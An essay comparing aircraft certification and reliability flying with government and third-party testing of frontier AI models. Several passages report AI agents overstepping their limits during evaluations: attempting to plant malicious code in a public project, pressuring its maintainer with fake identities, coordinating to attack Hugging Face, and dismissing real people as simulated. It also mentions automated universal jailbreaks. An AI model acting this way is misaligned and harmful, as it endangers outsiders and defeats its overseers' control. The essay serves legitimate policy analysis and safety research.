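Attackers can automate their work too. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

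Automation is also less help in finding harms that nobody has defined. GPT-Red learns from rewards it receives when an attack achieves a specified result, such as making a model leak data. A similar system could have searched for flattery in GPT-4o only if someone at OpenAI had first decided that flattery was a failure and worked out how to recognise it.

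## Government testers and unreleased AI models, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI cooperated with AISI's red-teamers when they attacked GPT-5.5, and supplied the malicious queries they used. Government testers in Britain and the United States depend on such cooperation because developers give them access to unreleased models voluntarily. The testers can report what they find but can't grant or refuse certification, so the developer decides whether to release the model.

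### The first agreements

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in 2023, and in April 2024 they agreed to develop tests together. That August, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements didn't provide for any public account of the tests, and they didn't cover some leading developers.

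The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements to fit the administration's AI Action Plan. This brought the number of developers taking part to five.

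Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Officials from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on models that were still unreleased. It didn't say how many had led a developer to change or delay a model, which would measure the evaluations' effect better than the total does.

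CAISI is small for this amount of work. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of director after four days in April, and his successor resigned within months. In November the head of NIST, the parent agency, was also acting director of CAISI, which by then had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

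### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

In early May, the press reported that Claude Mythos Preview had prompted the administration to consider a mandatory review of models before release. President Trump signed an order on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that made the review voluntary. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a four-part process.

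1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and choose a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
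4. The developer and the government together choose which trusted partners get early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

The order explicitly doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. The 30 days are a maximum, with no minimum. The threshold only determines which models the government asks to see, and doesn't directly affect whether a developer may release them. Early access gives defenders time to prepare.

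The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities. CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers as well, but the order gives its parent department, Commerce, only an advisory role. A developer could therefore deal with the NSA about cyberattacks and CAISI about everything else.

A White House official said the framework for testing AI models was ready by its August deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

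According to the Congressional Research Service, such a review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Outsiders can sometimes find out whether a developer took part, but they can't judge the criteria without seeing them.

### Whether AISI has to wait for Washington

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, which published *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

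The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before the report. The US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

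AISI's recent experience only partly fits that description. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but hadn't received Claude Mythos 5.1. Both facts are consistent with the policy if US agencies had finished with Astra before AISI tested it. Otherwise, the policy was newer or less strict than the official suggested.

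Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations. According to Enikos's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico report, the company also said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones. AISI may therefore only have to wait for access. But if the developer releases a model in the meantime, AISI's tests come too late to influence the release.

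The American reason for going first is sensible. A model that finds flaws in widely used software will find them in government software too, and each additional tester is another place where the model or its results could leak. But a second institute can catch what the first misses. Suppose each institute misses a certain danger 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because testers who use similar methods may miss the same things, just as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes.

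### What each kind of tester gets

An FAA test pilot and a government AI tester both examine a product that someone else built and wants to sell. Their positions differ as follows.

| | FAA test pilot | Government AI tester |
|---|---|---|
| Test article | An aircraft that the applicant has declared to match its design and inspectors have checked | The version the developer supplies, often with fewer safeguards |
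| Design data | Drawings, specifications and the company's flight test report | What the developer agrees to share |
| Time | Until the applicant has shown compliance | What the developer allows, or up to 30 days under the executive order |
| Choice of tests | The rules set what the applicant must show, and the FAA picks which tests to repeat | The testers choose, within the access they have |
| Repeating a test | The FAA can insist on it before certification | Possible while access lasts |
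| Publication | The approval and operating limits are public, but most company test data are not | At the government's discretion, subject to secrecy and confidentiality terms |
| Refusing approval | The FAA can withhold the certificate | No such power |

The FAA column describes the agency's powers, although delegates at the manufacturer often use them on its behalf.

The AI tester has some advantages. CAISI can keep testing a model after release under the same agreement, and a tester can run many copies of a model at once. Classified testing also lets experts compare a model with attack methods that the government wouldn't show to a company.

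The biggest practical gap may be in identifying the test article, the version of the model that was tested. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and outsiders had to work out which one resembled the released model. A developer could easily fix this by giving the testers a statement of conformity. The statement would identify the weights with a digital fingerprint, list every difference in safeguards, tools and system prompt between the tested and released versions, and explain why each difference did or didn't matter. This would need no new law and would reveal little about how the model works.

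Design data are harder to get. The Congressional Research Service says a possible drawback for companies in the voluntary scheme is more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. An aircraft manufacturer has to answer comparable questions to get a certificate.

### Why the missing certificate matters

The FAA doesn't issue a certificate unless the evidence shows that the aircraft's design complies. Without that evidence, the manufacturer has to change the aircraft, fly more tests or give up. An AI developer, however, can release a model even if the testers reach no conclusion.

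METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol show the difference. METR isn't a government body, but it was in the same position. It considered none of its numbers robust, and it had no power to require another test. If an aircraft manufacturer had three incompatible stall speeds, one more than twenty times another, it would have to find out what had gone wrong before it could get a certificate.

The public also learns something from a certificate even when most of the evidence is secret. Passengers don't need to read the flight test report because they know the FAA had to be satisfied before the airline could fly the aircraft. If CAISI tests a model and publishes nothing, the public learns only that a test took place.

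Some public bodies have influence without the power to approve products. The NTSB can't ground an aircraft or change a regulation, but it publishes its investigations, and the Department of Transportation must respond to its recommendations in writing. American car manufacturers certify their own cars without prior government approval. The government sets the safety standards the cars must meet, crash-tests some models and publishes the results so buyers can see how they performed.

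CAISI has lost some of these advantages. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials might suppress or soften results that embarrass the technology industry. Others think the arrangement could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, but outsiders would find it hard to detect political interference if the evaluations aren't published.

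The US government can still restrict releases, though. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic that Bloomberg describes as a ban on releasing the company's latest models to any foreign national. A company that has seen this happen may hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" test. But such controls are much cruder than certification. The government acted only after the release, and no published standard existed that Anthropic could have met beforehand to avoid the restriction.

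### The case for voluntary access

Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that it is fast. CAISI wrote its agreements to be flexible so that it could respond quickly to new developments, whereas a list of tests written into law could soon be useless. METR introduced its current test suite in January 2026, and by May it was warning that the suite couldn't reliably measure the best models.

Secrecy is another reason, because developers would probably be less willing to hand over a model without safeguards if the testers might publish how to misuse it. The executive order therefore provides for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and checks on insiders. But the Congressional Research Service notes that government systems full of sensitive details about AI models could attract attackers.

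Voluntary cooperation also gives testers help from the people who know the model best. De Zoete credits AISI's "trusted relationships" for its access to models that represent large jumps in ability. A hostile developer could comply with a legal duty but supply a poor harness and little advice, which would make the model look weaker than it is. The testers might not notice.

These are good arguments for letting testers change their methods quickly and keep some of them secret, but weaker arguments against agreeing on a standard before a test. The FAA writes special conditions for features that its rules don't cover, so a regulator can handle new features without waiting for a new law. For each new model, an AI institute could agree with the developer on what the tests should show and which results would count as failure. It could publish those terms but keep the prompts and attack methods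 secret.

### Access and evidence

The main objection to voluntary testing is the title of a 2026 Brookings article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. The article is about how to ensure that results are useful once AI companies have given outside evaluators access to their operations. If a developer announces only that government experts had a model for two weeks, a customer can't tell which version they tested, which dangers they looked for, what would have worried them or whether they found a serious problem.

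Even with full access, testers need to know what to look at. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older evaluations would check only whether it had booked the right one. The agent could pass despite making a huge mistake along the way, which testers would find only by examining every step. According to the Associated Press, there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even in simple cases like this.

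The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, objects to how the executive order divides the work. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services for federal use. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access.

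The proposal would make the assessors independent of the developers but less independent of the NSA, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They might still catch technical errors, since they would be checking someone else's work. But better decisions about which models are "covered" would only improve the government's choice of models to examine, and developers could still release those models whatever the examination found.

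Congress could go further and require testing by law, which would stop developers from opting out. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft on transparency and security testing. A legal duty to test would create something like a type certificate only if it also specified what a model had to show and who could refuse approval.

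### Embedded evaluators and auditors

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). An embedded evaluator could follow a model's development and see incidents as they happen, instead of testing a finished checkpoint for a few days. METR had argued that outsiders would need this kind of access to find out whether models are learning to evade monitoring.

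METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research gives some idea of what such access can achieve, since no test of a released model would have shown the speedup. But METR began that work a month before Amodei's commitment, so the estimate isn't evidence that the commitment changed anything.

Evaluators embedded in AI companies are not regulators, and the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit their access and stop using them. An evaluator who expects to need access again next year has a reason to avoid publicly disagreeing with the company, much as a manufacturer's employee who acts for the FAA may feel pressure from their employer. After the 737 MAX accidents, Congress made it illegal for aircraft companies to interfere with such employees. Evaluators at AI companies would have to rely on their contracts, unless other laws protect them.

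Trump and leading AI executives agreed on an accord in late September. According to Hindustan Times's *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies will work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to prevent their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The accord is voluntary, and by early November the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press.

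The designers' intention is a poor criterion for an audit. Designers may not have written down what they intended, which leaves the auditor little to check the system against. Even when they have, the system may do exactly what they wanted and still be dangerous. On the Lion Air flight, for example, MCAS responded to its sensor reading as Boeing had designed it to.

The administration has been stricter about incidents. In October, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House group that coordinates AI policy, told companies they must report and fix security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Its statement didn't specify a penalty for companies that don't comply. Aircraft manufacturers also have to report certain failures and defects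 to the FAA, which can suspend or revoke their type certificates.

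## Testing under service conditions: the Eclipse 500 jet and AI agents on live networks

In 1947 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote American aviation rules, required a new kind of flight test after a study of failures in service that tests before approval had missed. According to its *Service Tests for Aircraft* (1947), new models tended to need a great deal of maintenance at first, and accidents were more likely until engineers had dealt with the troublesome parts. The Board wanted extra flights before certification to bring out those faults. Its rule left the number of hours to depend on how complex the aircraft was, how many new features it had, and how much experience people already had with the model and its parts.

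### Flying as if in service

This became function and reliability testing, the 150 or 300 hours of flying now required before certification. The FAA (2018) gives the procedure in an appendix to its flight test guide. FAA engineers first list the parts and systems to check and note any conditions likely to be critical. An FAA test pilot takes part in every flight. A company pilot is normally in command, but FAA pilots also fly the aircraft.

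The crew then uses everything on the aircraft repeatedly, in the sequences and combinations likely to occur in service. In a compliance test, the crew might extend the flaps at one specified speed and weight, whereas in reliability flying they might extend them at the end of a long, cold descent, just after lowering the wheels, and again three hours later at another airport.

The crew has to watch for likely sources of pilot error, excessive workload and poor coordination. They also fly with some equipment switched off or treated as broken, because airlines may operate with some items out of order. Mechanics follow their normal maintenance procedures and look for parts that are beginning to fail. Either the company or the FAA logs every defect, difficulty and unusual characteristic, along with any action taken in response. The crew rechecks any items the company redesigns during the programme.

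The British CAA's *GM 21.A.35(b)(2) Objective and Content of Function and Reliability Testing* similarly calls for a continuous schedule of flights, from a representative range of airfields and in representative weather. Where possible, an operator should help define the conditions.

The FAA recommends that the company fly the whole programme on a single aircraft built to production standard, and use others for the compliance tests. If the engine type is new, one set of engines must complete all 300 hours. Splitting the hours between aircraft can miss faults that take time to develop. If a part wears out after 200 hours, a 300-hour programme on one aircraft will reveal it, but two aircraft flying 150 hours each won't.

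A company can count other flying toward its official test hours. Two hours of airline crew training or similarly intensive flying count as one hour of official testing, as do five hours of miscellaneous flying. The company must keep adequate records of these flights and list the differences between the aircraft it used and the official test aircraft.

### The Eclipse 500

In 1950 the Board exempted aircraft of 6,000 pounds or less from the tests because it thought they cost manufacturers too much for the safety gained. Most aircraft that light were personal aircraft with one piston engine. Five decades later, a new company, Eclipse Aviation, designed a jet below that weight. The Eclipse 500 had two engines of a new type, room for six people and an integrated computer system with no standby instruments.

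If the aircraft had been heavier, its new engines would have required 300 hours of reliability flying before certification. Eclipse volunteered to fly 200 hours, half of them after certification. It finished the first 100 on 29 September 2006, and the FAA issued the type certificate the next day. The FAA's *Special Certification Review* (2008), written by a team that had not worked on the original project, found that nobody had set pass/fail criteria for these flights, because the FAA's certification team didn't consider them a requirement. The FAA still accepted the results as part of the evidence that the aircraft met two rules on equipment and systems.

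The flights revealed faults. For example, messages that the flaps had failed kept appearing after engine start. Eclipse added a procedure to the flight manual before certification and later corrected the software error that caused the messages.

Operators then filed 85 service difficulty reports between 29 July 2007 and 13 May 2008, covering 28 aircraft, 27 of them flown by the air taxi company DayJet. Eclipse had delivered about 235 aircraft by the time of the review, but private owners didn't have to report problems, so 85 is a minimum. From November 2007 to November 2008, the FAA also issued six airworthiness directives (binding orders to correct an unsafe condition) for the Eclipse 500.

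The largest group of reports, 13, concerned conflicting airspeed readings. Water had collected in the airspeed probes, which had no drain, and froze at altitude. The readings returned to normal when the aircraft descended into warmer air. The problem had never occurred in certification testing, because most of those flights were in a dry climate and clear weather.

The review team concluded that the Eclipse 500 had met the rules in all four areas the team examined, and that most of the reports reflected reliability problems separate from the FAA's minimum standards. An aircraft can therefore pass its compliance tests and still be unreliable, which is why the Board originally required service tests.

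*FAA's Certification of the Eclipse EA-500 Very Light Jet* (Scovel, 2008), the Transportation Department inspector general's testimony to Congress, is more critical. Scovel found it troubling that many of the reports appeared to relate to design issues. In his most serious example, on 5 June 2008, a throttle failure drove an Eclipse 500's engines to maximum power as the jet approached Chicago Midway airport. The pilots consulted the emergency procedures and shut down one engine, and the other then fell to idle and stopped responding. They landed without injuries. FAA engineers later found flaws in the engine control software that Eclipse should have resolved before certification.

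The throttle assembly had failed after 238 hours. If the assembly on a test aircraft had lasted equally long, a 300-hour programme on that one aircraft would have reached the failure, but a 200-hour programme would not.

The FAA considered seven problems with the Eclipse 500 in its proposal to extend the tests to light jets, *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (2010). It judged that a mandatory programme might have found five of them: the trim faults, the water trap, engine surges due to carbon build-up, and the problems with the brakes and tyres. It thought the programme would have been less likely to find the throttle software flaw or the autopilot's sensitivity to turbulence, because the crew would have had to reproduce the conditions that caused them.

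The autopilot mattered because the FAA had approved the aircraft for a single pilot. Eclipse had tested the workload and found it acceptable for one pilot as long as the autopilot was working, but in service the autopilot often disconnected, even in light turbulence. Test flights without it could have shown how a lone pilot would cope, even if nobody had found out why it disconnected.

### Whether the Eclipse justified the new rule

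In 2011 the FAA ended the weight exemption for turbine-powered aircraft. The final rule, *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (2011), includes an estimate of costs and benefits, and the costs allow for a test programme 10% longer than the minimum.

The whole benefit comes from finding one problem, the faulty probes. The FAA put the cost of correcting them at $2.5 million for all 264 Eclipse 500s registered in the United States. It estimated that a mandatory programme would have had at least a 70% chance of finding the fault before certification, which gives an expected saving of about $1.8 million.

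However, the FAA (2008) had limited its directive on these probes to aircraft with serial numbers below 65. The last two rows below give the estimate if only those 64 aircraft needed the correction, at the same cost per aircraft.

| | Engine type already in use | New engine type |
|---|---|---|
| Length of programme | 165 hours | 330 hours |
| Cost | $317,000 | $634,000 |
| Expected saving, 264 aircraft | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
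| Saving divided by cost | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Expected saving, 64 aircraft | $424,000 | $424,000 |
| Saving divided by cost | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The Eclipse 500 belongs in the right-hand column because its engines were new. On the narrower count, the tests would have cost more than they saved. That count may be too low, since later aircraft may have needed the same change on the production line. The FAA also left out the other directives and the possibility of an accident. The benefit of avoiding one fatal crash would exceed every figure in the table. The rule may well have been worth its cost, but the evidence is weak for the FAA's claim that the benefits are three to six times the costs.

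The 70% is also uncertain. If a fault appears at random about once every $m$ hours, the probability that it appears at least once in $T$ hours is

$$1-e^{-T/m}$$

If a 300-hour programme has a 70% chance of revealing the fault, the fault appears about once in 250 hours. The 100 hours that Eclipse flew before certification would then have had a 33% chance of revealing it. But these figures assume flying in damp air. In a desert, $m$ is far larger, so adding hours hardly helps.

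Manufacturers objected to the rule. Cessna argued that if a company put a proven turbine engine in a simple, well-developed aircraft, 150 more hours of testing would probably reveal nothing that proper certification tests had missed. It wanted the requirement to depend on factors such as the number of complex integrated systems. The FAA replied that agreeing on a definition of such systems would be difficult and cause delay. Rolls-Royce wanted the FAA to exempt propeller aircraft with turbine engines, but the FAA refused because an aircraft's complexity doesn't depend only on its engines.

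Cessna's criterion is closer to the reasoning of 1947, which based the amount of flying on complexity and experience. A rule based on a weight limit or engine type is easier to apply, but the Eclipse shows that such a rule can become obsolete.

Another commenter, Aero-Cert, objected to basing the rule on the Eclipse's certification at all, and an individual argued that an experienced company would have avoided Eclipse's problems. They had a point, because any new aircraft will generate some reports, and the FAA didn't compare the Eclipse with a similar jet that had flown the full programme. The FAA nonetheless described the deficiencies of the voluntary programme as "direct empirical evidence" of the benefits of a mandatory one.

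The Eclipse's manufacturer had never certified an aircraft before, and its avionics supplier had completed only 23 of 65 software tests when the FAA issued the certificate. If the supplier had finished those tests, some of the later faults might have been avoided even without more flying. The Eclipse shows that compliance tests can miss serious reliability problems, but one aircraft type isn't enough to estimate how many of those problems 150 or 300 hours of flying would catch.

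### AI agents on the open internet

AI testers rarely run anything like this programme. In July 2026, AISI unintentionally obtained some similar evidence when it had AI agents compare two cyber ranges like those it had used for Mythos Preview. Agents are models that use tools to work through many steps on their own. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute left internet access on so the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities.

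On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. They found that agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

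Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%. If each run has a probability $p$ of including such an action, testers who want a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected run need

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

runs. For $p=0.082$ this is about 35, and across the confidence interval it ranges from about 19 to 74. But the average hides large differences between models.

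| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% | 103 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% | Unknown |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% | 35 |

If AISI had tested each of the seven models five times, it would have had only about a 73% chance of seeing an affected run among the 35, given the rates in the table. The chance is that low because nearly all the risk would have been in the five runs with Mythos 5. The 8% therefore reflects AISI's mix of models and is a poor guide to any one of them.

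The runs weren't independent either. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. The intervals therefore understate the uncertainty.

AISI's set-up also differed from ordinary use because it tested the models without classifiers, and the public can't get them that way. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible unless the agent went beyond its limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to overstep, although some agents did so even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it didn't think models with alignment training needed such instructions.

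Because of these differences, the rate poorly predicts how often customers will see the behaviour. The behaviour still matters, because users also set impossible tasks by mistake and forget to state obvious limits. In reliability flying, the crew deliberately looks for human errors of this kind.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* presents the incident as evidence of a growing problem of control. AISI also thinks such behaviour could become more common, but one set of runs can't establish a trend. To look for one, testers would need to repeat the same task with successive models.

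### Moving the test into a simulation

AISI next investigated whether it could study the behaviour without involving real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replications of the original evaluation. In the replications, Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It had done the same in the original incident, when the people were real.

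The researchers also asked the model directly about some of the situations. It frequently attacked even where it had stated that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning shows that it thinks the situation is simulated.

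That advice is sound, because a model that wrongly believes real people are simulated is dangerous to them. Mythos 5 dismissed its situation as a test even though its surroundings were real. This weakens one argument for testing on the live internet, which is that real surroundings would stop a model from making that mistake.

A simulation still has to reproduce the features that affect the result. AISI can compare its replications with one real incident, which is useful but far less evidence than the flight data the FAA wants in support of a simulator.

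AISI later used a full simulation to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to TNW, Astra completed an unrequested software supply-chain attack against targets outside the task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, testers would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such attack within about 9 runs of Astra or 46 of Sol.

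OpenAI's own test had produced the opposite ranking, with only Sol going beyond its authorised target. Both results could be correct, because the tasks, the versions of Astra and the definitions of a violation may have differed. But a customer who saw only one result could easily misjudge which model stays within its limits.

### When a test harms outsiders

A realistic test can affect people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack.

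The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It later paused some training, and a US senator opened an investigation into the company.

Seven hundred out of 1,200 is 58%, but that isn't the probability that a single agent would attack, because the agents were communicating and one agent's decision could influence hundreds of others. Statistically, the incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200.

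AISI responded much faster once alerted, but its agents had begun taking unsanctioned actions on 25 July, three days before the first alert. In both cases, the testers learned what was happening too late to prevent it. An FAA pilot is on board throughout a reliability flight, and other FAA staff may board only with the test pilot's permission, but the software maintainer whom AISI's agent targeted had no such protection.

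AISI has since decided that staff must justify internet access in future evaluations. It is also introducing finer controls on network traffic, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. In a follow-up post in October, AISI (2026) adds that a test environment must prevent harm even when the model behaves unexpectedly.

### Internal use as a test

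A developer can also learn from its employees' use of a model before release, as OpenAI did with Sol. Limited internal use is especially helpful for models that work on a task for hours or days, because some failures may develop only after a long chain of actions.

This resembles the ferry flights, demonstrations and training flights for which the FAA gives partial credit. By analogy, a developer that wanted credit for internal use would need to record what went wrong, how the internal version differed from the public one, and how many tasks the model carried out. That total would need to include uneventful tasks, because a failure rate can't be calculated from incidents alone.

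Nobody has worked out how many hours of internal use equal one hour of a planned test. A ratio of five to one would be arbitrary for AI. For some risks, no amount of internal use would be enough, because employees are unlikely to attack the model and they use it for the ordinary work of one unusual group.

The FAA also encourages manufacturers to let operators fly new aircraft under provisional certificates to gain wider experience. An AI developer could similarly give a model to a few outside businesses and monitor it closely, which would test the model with users and tasks that in-house testing wouldn't include.

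### A reliability test for an AI agent

The FAA's appendix could be a starting point for testing an agent that, for example, handles email, files and purchases for a small business. The table covers the appendix's main items.

| Reliability flying | Possible version for an agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Production-standard aircraft | The release checkpoint with its final prompt, tools and safeguards | Well |
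| 150 or 300 hours | A number of complete tasks, fixed beforehand | The principle does, the figures don't |
| One aircraft throughout | One copy that keeps its memory and accounts between tasks | Only for faults that build up |
| Use in likely sequences | Tasks from real businesses, in the order in which they arise | Partly, because the variety is much greater |
| Attention to crew error | Ordinary employees give vague instructions and approve the agent's actions | Well |
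| Equipment treated as broken | A tool stops working, a password expires or a classifier is off | Well |
| Inspections between flights | Reviewers read complete records of tasks and look for near misses | Well, but slowly |
| Log of every defect | A log of every unrequested action and what anyone did about it | Well |
| FAA pilot on every flight | An outside observer who can stop the test | Only if the developer agrees |
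| Recheck of changed items | Repeat tests after any change to the agent | Poorly after retraining |

The agent should work on copies of email, banking and shopping services, or behind strict network controls, so that its mistakes can't affect strangers. The developer should switch off classifiers only in that closed environment. It should also write down beforehand which events would fail the agent and which would only need a correction, since Eclipse had no such criteria for its voluntary flights.

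The developer could use the $3/n$ rule to choose the number of tasks. To show with 95% confidence that serious unrequested actions occur in no more than 1 in 1,000 tasks, it would need about 3,000 tasks without such an action. At eight hours each, these would take 24,000 hours, which 100 copies could complete in ten days. Reviewers who spent 20 minutes on each record would need 1,000 hours.

But 100 copies running for ten days can't replace one copy running for three months. An agent that keeps notes may store a mistaken instruction in its first week and act on it in its tenth, even though its weights don't wear out as a throttle assembly does. The test would therefore need many separate tasks to find rare failures and a few long runs to find failures that build up over time.

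Rechecking after a change is harder to adapt to AI models. When Eclipse added a drain to its airspeed probe, engineers knew which part had changed and could concentrate on the systems connected to it. Retraining a model may change behaviour that nobody intended to alter, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. A strict developer would therefore restart the whole count after each retraining, but a developer that retrained every week to fix a fault would never finish a three-month run.

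As a partial solution, the FAA may accept a different test instead of more flying. Engineers test the old and new parts under intensified versions of the conditions that caused the failure. A developer could likewise run the old and new versions of an agent on harsher variants of a task that had gone wrong. If the old version failed in 9 of 43 runs and the new one in none of 43, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about 1 in 400 comparisons. That would be good evidence that the developer had reduced this failure, provided it hadn't trained the new version on the same variants. The developer would still have to repeat the ordinary tasks to find out whether the retraining had caused a different failure.

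## Time and schedule pressure: the Gulfstream G650 accident and AI release timetables

On 2 April 2011 a Gulfstream G650, a new business jet, stalled during a test take-off at Roswell, New Mexico. It slid off the runway and burned, killing the two pilots and two flight test engineers on board. Gulfstream was trying to meet a certification deadline less than six months away. *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), the NTSB's report on the accident, describes how the company had explained away two earlier warnings.

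### The take-off at Roswell

The flight was part of Gulfstream's development testing, which the FAA did not formally oversee. The crew was measuring how the aircraft took off with one engine failed. One pilot pulled the right engine back to idle at about 105 knots, and the other began raising the nose at about 127. The outer part of the right wing stalled just as the aircraft left the ground, before the stall warning came on. The aircraft rolled right, the wingtip struck the runway, and the pilots couldn't level the wings.

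The aircraft then hit a concrete structure, which ruptured a fuel tank. The NTSB found that the impact was survivable. Three of the four people aboard had left their seats before smoke and fire killed them.

This was the twelfth take-off of the morning. In each of the previous eleven, the aircraft had been 4 to 12 knots above its target speed when it reached 35 feet, and the planned tolerance was 2 knots. The target was the take-off safety speed, or V2, which is the speed required at that height with one engine failed. Exceeding V2 isn't dangerous in itself, but a faster take-off needs a longer runway, and Gulfstream had guaranteed that the G650 could take off from a 6,000-foot runway.

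### Why the pilots couldn't reach the target speeds

Gulfstream had set V2 at the lowest value the rules allow, 1.13 times the reference stall speed. For the earlier GIV jet, its engineers had first calculated V2 from the lowest speed at which the aircraft could leave the ground. The result was slightly below the legal minimum, so they used the minimum and worked backward to the other take-off speeds.

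The engineers assumed that the same method would suit the G650. But the FAA had changed the reference speed and the multiplying factor in 2002, and the G650 couldn't reach 35 feet at a speed as low as the new minimum allowed. They had also used the differences between take-off speeds from another Gulfstream, the G550.

On the run before the accident, the plan was to lift off at 133 knots and reach 35 feet at 136, a gain of 3 knots. The aircraft lifted off at 135 knots and had gained 10 knots by 35 feet. After the accident, Gulfstream used a computer simulation to recalculate the speeds for the conditions of the final take-off.

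| Point in the take-off | Target on the day | Recalculated speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot starts to raise the nose | 127 knots | 137 knots |
| Aircraft lifts off | 132 knots | 140 knots |
| Aircraft reaches 35 feet | 135 knots | 150 knots |

The low target speeds brought the wing closer to a stall. At 132 knots, the wing needs a lift coefficient about 12% higher than at 140 knots to carry the same weight, so the pilot has to raise the nose further.

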